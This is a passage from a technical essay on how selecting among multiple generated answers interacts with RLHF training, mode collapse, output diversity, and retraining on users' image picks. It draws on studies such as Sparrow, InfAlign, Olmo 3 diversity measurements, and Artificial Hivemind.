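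Raters accepted other errors too. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer both plausible and supported. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which raters found 59.3% of the supervised model's best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Raters had been told not to count an answer as supported if they knew it was false, and their comments suggest they could see some of these claims were untrue. Menick and colleagues note that the training data had not dealt with edge cases where a quotation is metaphorical, satirical or about a fictional world. Picking from more candidates by the same standard can't correct these errors.

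### Sparrow's apparently contrary result

Later in 2022, another DeepMind team, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, reported in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that "RL and reranking are complementary." They built Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web and follows 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. For each reply, Sparrow generated four candidates directly and four more after searching, then showed the one with the best combined score from two reward models, one trained on preferences and one on rule violations.

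Raters preferred reranked replies whether the model was only prompted, fine-tuned on good examples, or trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned model reranking eight candidates did best overall, both in raters' preferences and in resisting people who tried to make it break the rules.

This conflicts with WebGPT less than it seems to. Glaese and colleagues tested whether reranking improves a reinforcement-learned model, whereas OpenAI's disappointing finding was that reinforcement learning barely improves a reranked one. Both can be true of the same system, and they appear to be true of Sparrow. Raters found 68% of the reinforcement-learned model's cited answers plausible and supported when it chose between two candidates, and 78% when it chose among eight, a gain of ten points. The supervised model with eight candidates reached 76%, so reinforcement learning added only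 two points, which is within the margin of error.

Sparrow's design also favored the second selection. Half the candidates used search results and half did not, so they differed in at least one important way even if training had made the generator more uniform. The reranker multiplied the preference score by an average of the rule scores, while training added the preference and rule scores together and gave further rewards for conciseness and valid formatting. Glaese and colleagues therefore tested a second selection that was closely related but not identical to the first.

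### Reading the remaining gain from samples

A developer can estimate how much a live pick would still add without paying any raters. Meta measured what is needed for this estimate while training its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. For each prompt, it generated up to 100 answers, scored them all with a reward model, and plotted the highest and median scores against the number of answers. With more answers, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed level. The gap between them is the reward gained by taking the best answer instead of a typical one.

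Meta treated this gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning the generator on its own best answers, but it also measures the gain from having the same reward model pick the best answer each time the generator is used. If scores for a prompt are roughly normal, the gap averages 1.03 standard deviations with four answers and 2.51 with 100, so picking the best of four gains about 41% as much as picking the best of 100. If a round of training shrinks the gap at 100 answers from 2.5 points to 1.0, the gain from picking the best of four falls from 1.03 points to 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chosen answer's chance of beating a typical one then falls from about 74% to 60%.

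A developer who samples at too low a temperature would underestimate how much selecting again could still raise the score. Temperature controls how often a generator uses less likely words, and a higher setting produces more varied answers. Meta found that RLHF changed which temperature gave the highest maximum score. For the RLHF-trained model, the best setting was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling between 10 and 100 answers.

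How much the gap means also depends on how well the reward model ranks similar answers. Meta's annotators recorded how much better they found the preferred answer. On their helpfulness comparisons, the reward model agreed with them 81% of the time when they had called the preferred answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. If training makes drafts more alike, more of the choices among them are close, and more of the measured gap is noise.

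The gap can also understate how much a chooser with different standards gains from picking. If four letters have the same reward score but only one cites the right statute, the curves show no gain from choosing among them.

### Training for the pick that follows

Nakano and colleagues suggested adapting reinforcement learning to improve the result after best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) compares the two ways to connect training with a later pick. A developer can train the generator to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n would have chosen. One round of this makes the generator only as good as the original model with best-of-n. Alternatively, the developer can keep the pick and train the generator to supply better candidates for it.

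The second approach needs a different objective from ordinary RLHF, which maximizes the average reward of a single answer. Suppose one generator always writes letters with a reward of 0.6, while another writes letters with a reward of 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. RLHF favors the first because its average is higher, 0.6 against 0.55. But the best of four letters from the second generator has an average reward of 0.86, because at least one of the four gets 0.9 in 15 cases out of 16, while the best of four from the first still gets 0.6.

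In *InfAlign* (2025), Balashankar, Sun and colleagues prove that, for any later selection procedure, ordinary RLHF can still find the optimal generator if the developer first replaces the reward with a suitable one. They measure success by how often the trained generator's answer, after selection, beats the starting model's answer after the same selection. The replacement reward for an answer is how much this win rate would rise if the generator became slightly more likely to give that answer.

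Their practical method has three steps. The first is to calibrate the reward. The developer draws 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting model, and replaces the raw score of any new answer with u, the share of those 100 that it beats. This is necessary because a raw score of 2 might be outstanding for one question and mediocre for another.

Next, the developer transforms u so that differences near the top count for more. For best-of-N, the ideal transformation Φ has the slope

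Φ′(u) = N² × u^(N−1) × F(u)^(N−1)

where F(u) is the chance that the trained generator writes an answer at or below percentile u. The formula follows from how the contest works. A small improvement at percentile u changes the outcome only if the trained generator's other N − 1 answers are worse, which has probability F(u)^(N−1), and if the opponent's best answer is close to u, which becomes more likely as u rises.

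For N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so every percentile counts equally. For N = 4, before training has changed anything, F(u) equals u and the slope is 16 × u⁶. The slope is 0.25 at the median and 16 at the top, so a small improvement in a top answer counts 64 times as much as the same improvement in a median one. The exact transformation changes with the generator and has to be found by repeated calculation. Balashankar and colleagues found that the much simpler exp(10u) works almost as well for N = 4.

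The last step is to run ordinary RLHF on the transformed reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The team tested this method on helpfulness dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, using best-of-4. Its win rate was up to 3% higher than the best existing method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarization. Transformations designed for two or four candidates also beat the older methods with 32 candidates, so the developer doesn't need to know exactly how many options a user will look at. However, a larger reward model judged the comparisons, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The experiment shows that training a generator for a later pick by a reward model can improve the result, but it didn't test picks made by people.

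Training a generator for a person's selection would require guessing how that person chooses. The method assumes that the live selector ranks answers by the reward used in training. If that reward favors a confident tone, the transformation pushes the generator to produce a few extremely confident letters, which don't help a tenant who checks the law. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a version of this training in which the score that picks the answer can differ from the reward that training maximizes. In principle, a developer could simulate users who pick by approval and reward the generator only when the picked answer is correct. This would discourage appealing but wrong drafts, because they would receive no reward when picked. It would also require a reliable way to check correctness, which doesn't exist for letters to landlords.

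Computation is another obstacle, because training directly for the best of N normally means generating at least N answers to every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, get by with far fewer by assuming that the upper tail of the reward distribution is normal. They estimate the average and the spread of the highest-scoring answers in a small sample, then extrapolate to the best of a much larger one. If all the rewards are normal, the expected best of N is

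average reward + c × standard deviation

where c is 0 for a single answer and, as before, 1.03 for four. Suppose that training raises the average by 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.4. A user who takes the first draft gains 0.5, while a user who picks the best of four loses about 0.1. Training on this kind of objective counts lost variety as a cost, to the extent that it lowers the best score. Li and colleagues report better best-of-N results than standard reinforcement learning on instruction-following tasks, again with reward models as the judges.

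For tasks with a right answer, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show what this kind of training changes. Their objective is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches the same optimum if the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

where p is the success rate of the optimal generator on that question. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a question it answers correctly 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it gets right 90% of the time. Training puts most of its effort into hard questions and leaves the generator's behavior on easy ones nearly alone. Because the developer can estimate p before training starts, this works with only one new answer per question at each training step.

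On math competition problems and difficult programming tasks, generators trained with k above 1 usually improved less on single answers than ordinarily trained ones, but overtook them given enough attempts. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the ScreenSpot-Pro test. Its method was about level with the alternatives at one attempt and up to 12 points ahead at 128, and its generator kept higher entropy throughout training.

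Programs can check these answers, so selection among them is close to perfect. A chatbot company whose users judge answers by reading them would recover less of the quality it gave up in single answers, and none of it from users who always take the first answer.

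## How alike the options are, and whether choosing restores variety

*Mode collapse* occurs when training concentrates a generator's outputs on a few similar answers. People's preferences don't have to be strong to cause it.

### From a mild preference to identical drafts

Suppose the starting model has two ways of writing the tenant's letter, firm and friendly, and uses each half the time. Of the people who compare the two, 60% prefer the firm one. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The ideal RLHF generator multiplies the odds of the firm letter by exp(0.405/β), which for β = 0.1 is

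exp(4.05) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

The firm letter then makes up 98.3% of the output, and four independent drafts are all firm 93% of the time.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove a general version of this result. If a share p of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the ideal generator writes that answer with probability proportional to

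starting probability × p^(1/β)

For the two letters, this gives a ratio of 0.6¹⁰ to 0.4¹⁰, which is the same 58 to 1. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, a preference of 51% to 49% gives the favored letter 98% of the output.

In the worked model, this reweighting left normally distributed drafts as varied as before, but when there are only two kinds of letter, it concentrates the probability on one of them.

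How much users lose depends on why the raters split 60 to 40. They may have different tastes, with 60% of people wanting a firm letter and 40% a friendly one. Before training, a single draft has the tone the user wants 50% of the time, and a set of four includes at least one such draft 94% of the time. After training, the figures are 60% and 63%. Training has helped users who take the first draft, but it has reduced the benefit of choosing among four from 44 percentage points to 3.

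Alternatively, all raters may slightly prefer the firm letter but vote inconsistently. In that case, the firm letter is a little better for everyone, and concentrating on it does no harm. Slocum and colleagues used preference data in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to noise.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, because its single setting, β, controls both how closely the generator follows the starting model and how varied its output is. Removing the penalty doesn't help, since the ideal generator would then give only the answer with the highest reward.

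*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that collapse can occur even between answers with equal rewards. In an idealized version of training, each answer gets a push equal to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average, so common answers get a bigger push than equally good rare ones. Suppose a model writes good firm letters 6% of the time, equally good friendly letters 4% of the time, and useless letters otherwise. If good letters earn a reward of 1 and useless ones 0, then when useless letters have fallen to 1%, firm letters make up about 91% and friendly ones only 7.5%. The imbalance grows more slowly as the useless letters disappear, because the average reward gets closer to that of the good letters. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum would keep the original ratio of 6 to 4,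 but some current training recipes omit the penalty.

### Raters who like typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of mode collapse to another cause, *typicality bias*, which is raters' tendency to favor familiar text. The paper links this bias to established findings in cognitive psychology and confirms it in existing preference data. Raters tend to prefer the answer that was more probable under the model before preference training, even when both answers are equally correct.

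A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that raters add a bonus of 0.1 × log(starting probability) to an answer's reward. This is so weak that when one of two equally good answers is twice as likely as the other under the starting model, raters choose it only 52% of the time. In the RLHF solution, the bonus turns the starting probability into

starting probability^(1 + 0.1/β)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, training with β = 0.1 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 69% and 31%. Training with β = 0.01 raises them to the 11th power instead, which gives the first answer 99%.

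Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly also predicts their preference for familiar text. If the person choosing among four conventional drafts shares that preference, they will pick the most conventional one. That may be fine for a letter to a landlord, but if they want an original story, they are making the same mistake as the raters.

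### Variety lost during training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), measures variety after each stage of training. The team used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Each of 13 versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks. To measure variety in meaning, the team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

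Two of the Olmo models, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages with different data. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
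| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Both models end with about a third of the variety they started with, but preference training is not the main cause in either. Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers from only two other models, which left little for preference training to remove. Instruct learned from more sources and kept more variety until preference training began. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because Instruct also started from a fine-tuned version of Think.

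A third set of Olmo models skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the original variety on average. But they answered only 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated the effective number of different answers among the 16, which is 1 if all are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. This number fell from about 3.4 in the original model to 1.8 after training. For short stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

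In Think's stories, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety in meaning dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. Four drafts can therefore be worded quite differently and tell much the same story, so a user who skims them may think they have more choice than they do.

### Options from several vendors

A user might hope to get around this by asking several companies' models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the models' answers differ. The team collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. The main results cover 25 models. The team used embeddings to score how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

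Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes different models also used the same wording. Two models from the Qwen family wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

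Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the score for unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

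The low end of the range between models, 0.71, is about what different ideas would produce, so a user who mixes models might gain something by choosing ones that tend to disagree.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. Four answers drawn at random from this collection would all include a river 42% of the time. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with Schaeffer's team, which raises the chance of drawing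 four rivers to 66%.

But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect what people write. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but suspected that most submissions were AI-generated.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to these open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed. Reward models predicted the average judgment less well when people disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. A user's own choice may add the most in these cases, because the reward model is less accurate and the user may have a clear preference.

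### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On tasks with detailed formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was a real narrowing among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for math, 38% for one set of programming problems, and under 10% for another set, HumanEval, where nearly all of the lost variety had come from programs that didn't work.

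On the school math problems, about 8.5 of the original model's 16 answers were correct, and these included 1.7 different solutions. The trained models gave about 15 correct answers, with between 1.3 and 1.6 different solutions, so a user who wants the right answer has lost very little. Karouzos and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Shypula and colleagues, in which models trained on preferences gave more varied outputs than other models when only high-quality outputs counted.

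Losing variety can still matter when people have a good test for choosing among the options. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct produced at least one working program for 98.2% of problems, compared with 95.7% for Think. A programmer who can test all 16 programs would therefore do better with Instruct.

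Similar options can also mislead someone who can't test them, because agreement looks like confirmation. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception. Likewise, if all four of the tenant's drafts cite the same statute, that is only weak evidence that the statute applies, because drafts from one generator can all repeat the same mistake.

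Generators can also be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure how often two responses to the same prompt match, then divide the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On questions from three large public opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's programs were more varied than people's.

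Fine-tuning on enough human examples moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Mode collapse is therefore not inevitable in language models, although this fix requires examples of the variety the developer wants. A generator that is already more varied than people needs better selection rather than more variety.

### What happens when many people choose

Even when the options differ, letting people choose doesn't necessarily make the results more varied across a population. Suppose each user sees four metaphors for time, and each metaphor has an 80% chance of being about a river. If users pick at random, 80% of the chosen metaphors are about rivers. If they all prefer rivers, that share rises to 99.8%, and if they all avoid rivers when they can, it falls to 41%. Choice adds variety only when people's tastes differ from one another or from what the generator usually produces.

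In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) describe an online experiment in which people wrote short stories with no help from AI, with one story idea from a language model, or with up to five ideas. Other people then judged the stories. According to the published data, the final sample contains 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories by 600 evaluators.

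Evaluators found stories by writers who had AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were more alike than those written without AI, even though some writers could look at several AI ideas before starting. Each writer has a good reason to accept the help, because it improves their story and they never see how many others resemble it.

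The stories could resemble each other because the ideas were alike, because writers chose similar ones, or because writers kept too close to whatever they saw. Writers saw up to five ideas from one model, and these may all have been versions of what it would produce for anyone. The experiment also differs from the tenant's situation, because the writers used the ideas as starting points for stories they wrote themselves.

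*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4 essays did. It also cites brainstorming research by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, in which ideas people developed with ChatGPT were more alike than those developed without AI.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a follow-up to the story experiment, changes the source of the ideas. As its title indicates, an AI that takes on a range of personas can reduce the resemblance. That makes sense if the writers' ideas were alike because they came from the same source. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most experiments have tested only a few combinations of models, tasks and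 users, so it is uncertain how far either result extends to other settings.

### Asking for a more varied set

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the lack of variety alone. But the main change they tested was turning off the Think model's written reasoning, which made its answers less accurate without making them more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method, min-p, and found that most answers remained similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that human ratings had not shown that min-p increases variety.

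The simplest alternative is to ask for several answers at once. Asking for a joke about coffee in five separate conversations is likely to produce the most typical joke each time, whereas a model asked for five jokes in one conversation can avoid repeating the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user also asks for the probability of each joke. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program can then draw a joke at random according to the stated probabilities.

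Models may be able to describe more variety than they produce. *BehaviorBench* (2026) had models predict a population's behavior both by simulating one person at a time and by stating the whole distribution of responses directly. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human data.

For someone who wants options to choose from, asking for a list may help more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for both, did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked for up to 50 answers, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about one percentage point better when asked for probabilities too.

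Rewording the request helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to think of what most models would write and do something else. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that didn't fit any clear idea about doubled, so some of the answers that replaced the most common idea may not make much sense.

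All these methods work only if the model can still produce the alternatives. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can damage this ability. They fine-tuned three models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took the favored side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to the other side. Fine-tuning them only to recognize that answer restored much of the ability and mostly preserved their usual answers.

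This training was deliberately one-sided, so commercial models have probably lost less variety. Still, a tenant who asks a heavily trained chatbot for a firm letter and a friendly one could get two firm letters with different headings.

### Training for variety

Raising the temperature to get more variety can ruin the text. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Their preference-trained model often gave the doctor the same name, and both stories they print from it are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

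They instead propose *soft preference learning*, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. One setting, β, controls how closely the generator follows the starting model, and another, α, controls variety. The ideal generator then writes an answer with probability proportional to

starting probability^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. With α = 1, an option preferred 60% of the time makes up 60% of the output, apart from the influence of the starting model. The table applies this to the firm and friendly letters, with β = 0.1 and users whose tastes actually split 60 to 40.

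| | Firm letters | Users who get their preferred kind from one draft | Users who find it among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Ordinary RLHF (α = 0.1) | 98% | 60% | 63% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 88% | 58% | 76% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 60% | 52% | 93% |

When α is doubled, users who take one draft lose only about two percentage points, while users who choose among four gain about 13. In practice, Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1 worked best, because quality began to fall when α was too high. They suggest that part of the disagreement among raters is noise, which a generator shouldn't reproduce.

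Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often the generator gives that answer as a remedy. Training then no longer reinforces an answer more just because it is common, and in theory each answer's share of the output becomes proportional to its reward. This is easy to apply when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. For letters, the developer would first have to decide when two drafts count as the same letter.

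A developer can also reward answers directly for being different. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model answers the same request in six numbered roles, each assigned by the prompt. An answer earns a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a minimum. In 100 responses to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

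When the team removed the minimum score and rewarded variety alone, the answers were the most varied of all, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. The full method raised average accuracy on general tests from 62.9% to 73.2% when the model answered without its roles and without reasoning first. Quality fell on some creative tasks. On one test with reasoning turned on, variety tripled but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

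One example shows how a measure of variety can mislead. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Readers get more to choose from, but *To Kill a Mockingbird* fits the request better than most of the alternatives, and the repetition of "Night" and "Midnight" in the new titles suggests that these answers are also narrow, in a different way.

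Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to write several answers in a single response and rewarded it for each correct one. They tested it on medical cases with more than one plausible diagnosis, with three diagnoses per set. With ordinary training, only 62% of the diagnoses in a set were distinct. With the new training, all of them were, and the score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Writing three diagnoses together also took 43% fewer tokens than generating three separate responses.

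The accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. This drop seems to come from asking for a set of answers rather than from the new training, because the ordinary model's first answer was also right 42% of the time when the prompt asked for three diagnoses. Training for sets then improved the other answers. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer rose instead, from 29% to 49%.

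For the medical cases, the better format depends on whether the reader can check the diagnoses. A doctor who can order a blood test to decide among three possibilities benefits from seeing all three, but a patient who can't check them and accepts the first is better off with the model that gives only one.

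## Image grids: users pick, and the picks train the next model

A user's pick can also become training data for a later generator. Even a mild preference can then repeatedly narrow what people see. Researchers have studied this most in image services.

Midjourney is a service that generates a grid of four images from each written prompt. In 2023, people could use it in public channels on Discord, a chat platform. Someone who liked an image could request a larger version, called an upscale. Everyone in the channel could see these requests, so researchers could collect them as records of what people chose.

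For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded about 4.7 million images made from 1.7 million different prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only upscaled images, so it leaves out the pictures people passed over. Sun and colleagues built it to test how well AI models understand generated images, but *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025) lists it among the datasets used to fine-tune and evaluate image generators.

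*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) studied about 170,000 prompts from one of the Discord channels. Users upscaled an image for 25% of them. The researchers also trained a small image classifier to guess from the pictures alone whether a user had asked for an upscale. It was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. General visual appeal, at least the kind a small classifier can detect, therefore explains little of what people upscaled. Much of the rest presumably depends on what each user had in mind.

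### What retraining on picks does

Ferbach and colleagues study a loop in which a generator makes K images, a user picks one by the Luce rule, and the developer trains the next generator to imitate the picks. If the imitation is perfect, each image's new probability is its old one multiplied by

H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(K−1))]

The average is over the other K − 1 images that might appear in the same grid. H is above 1 for images that users pick more often than average, and it is always below K. In grids of four, a rare image that users pick every time it appears becomes almost four times as common, because it fills a quarter of the places in those grids but gets all the picks.

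Real users can also reject the whole grid, which the Luce rule doesn't allow. If users pick an image from only one grid in four, as in the Discord sample, the limit rises from 4 to 16.

Suppose a generator draws lighthouses equally often in two styles, glossy and plain, and users give the glossy style a reward 1 point higher. The table shows the share of glossy pictures after each round of retraining on only the pictures users pick.

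| Rounds of retraining | Grids of four | Very large grids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 73% |
| 2 | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the generator can reach. In the lighthouse example, this guarantees a rise of 0.20 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.31. After five rounds, the variance has fallen from 0.74 to 0.05, and the guaranteed rise is only 0.015. In the long run, the average reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes.

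The generator may still produce more than one picture, because images that tie for the highest reward stay in their original proportions to one another while all others disappear. The proof requires that a highest reward exist. With normally distributed rewards, which have no upper limit, and very large grids, the whole distribution would keep shifting toward higher rewards without getting narrower, as in the worked model.

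### One more pick, one more exponent

For very large grids, H becomes exp(r) divided by its average, so t rounds of retraining multiply an image's starting probability by exp(t × r). The result is the ideal RLHF generator with β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues note that this is surprising because the retraining only imitates the chosen images, without using a reward model or the rejected images.

Under the same formula, ordinary RLHF at the usual settings of β corresponds in strength to between 10 and 100 rounds of retraining on picks from very large grids.

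A user's pick acts as one more round of selection. Training has already weighted each image by exp(r/β), and picking by the Luce rule from a very large set multiplies that weight by exp(r). At β = 0.1, the exponent rises from 10r to 11r, so the pick adds a tenth to the selection training has already done. A pick from a grid of four adds less.

If the user's own reward s differs from the reward used in training, the exponent becomes r/β + s. Suppose training at β = 0.1 gave glossy lighthouses 1 point more than plain ones, while this user prefers plain ones by 1 point. The generator makes about 22,000 glossy pictures for every plain one, so only about one in 5,500 four-picture grids includes a plain one. With training at β = 1, the two preferences would cancel, and half of the user's picks from very large grids would be plain.

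### Simulated picks and real photographs

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, and a program simulating the user kept 2,500 of them for retraining. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, and the generator ended up making almost only airplanes.

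In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever that answer was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the ten classes' shares of the generated images became more unequal with each round, even though the reward seems to favor only clear pictures. A user who picks clear pictures could likewise change which subjects the next generator draws without preferring any subject.

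Adding real photographs prevented this. When they made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop of this kind stays close to the real data if picks make up less than 1/K of the training set. If λ is the ratio of picks to real images, the KL divergence from the real data is at most

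−log(1 − λ × (K − 1))

With grids of four and 10% picks, this limit is 0.41 nats, less than the 0.64 nats of a single best-of-four choice. The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. If each image kept in the CIFAR-10 experiment beat 19 others, the theorem would require 95% real photographs, but two-thirds were enough.

Real data also sets a minimum share for each image. When half of the training set is real, that minimum is half of the image's share in the real data. If the lighthouse generator is retrained on half picks from grids of four and half real pictures, with the real pictures split evenly between the styles, the glossy share settles at about 65% instead of approaching 100%.

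The results so far assume that all users share one reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to people who have different tastes and choose inconsistently. The average of exp(r) still rises when the model trains only on users' picks. The process still converges when training includes enough reference data, meaning data from outside the loop.

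Differences in taste can preserve variety even without real data. Suppose 60% of users always pick a glossy lighthouse if the grid contains one, and 40% always pick a plain one. With grids of four, retraining on the picks then settles at 68% glossy and 32% plain. The picks reflect how many people wanted each style, whereas ordinary RLHF treats a 60–40 split as a small lead in a single shared reward and, at β = 0.1, turns it into 98% to 2%. But a style wanted by fewer than a quarter of users would still die out under retraining on picks, because a rare image can become at most four times as common among the picks of the people who want it.

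### When the company also selects

A company prefers some outputs for its own reasons, such as how good they look in advertising. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop with two selectors, the model's owner and the public. The owner picks from a pool of outputs by the Luce rule, using its own reward, and trains the next model on these picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs using a different reward, and these picks join the dataset for the next round.

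The long-run result depends on which outputs users and the company like best. If they have the same favorites, only those survive, and variety disappears faster because the two agree more closely. If their favorites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive, so an output that users love but the company merely likes disappears.

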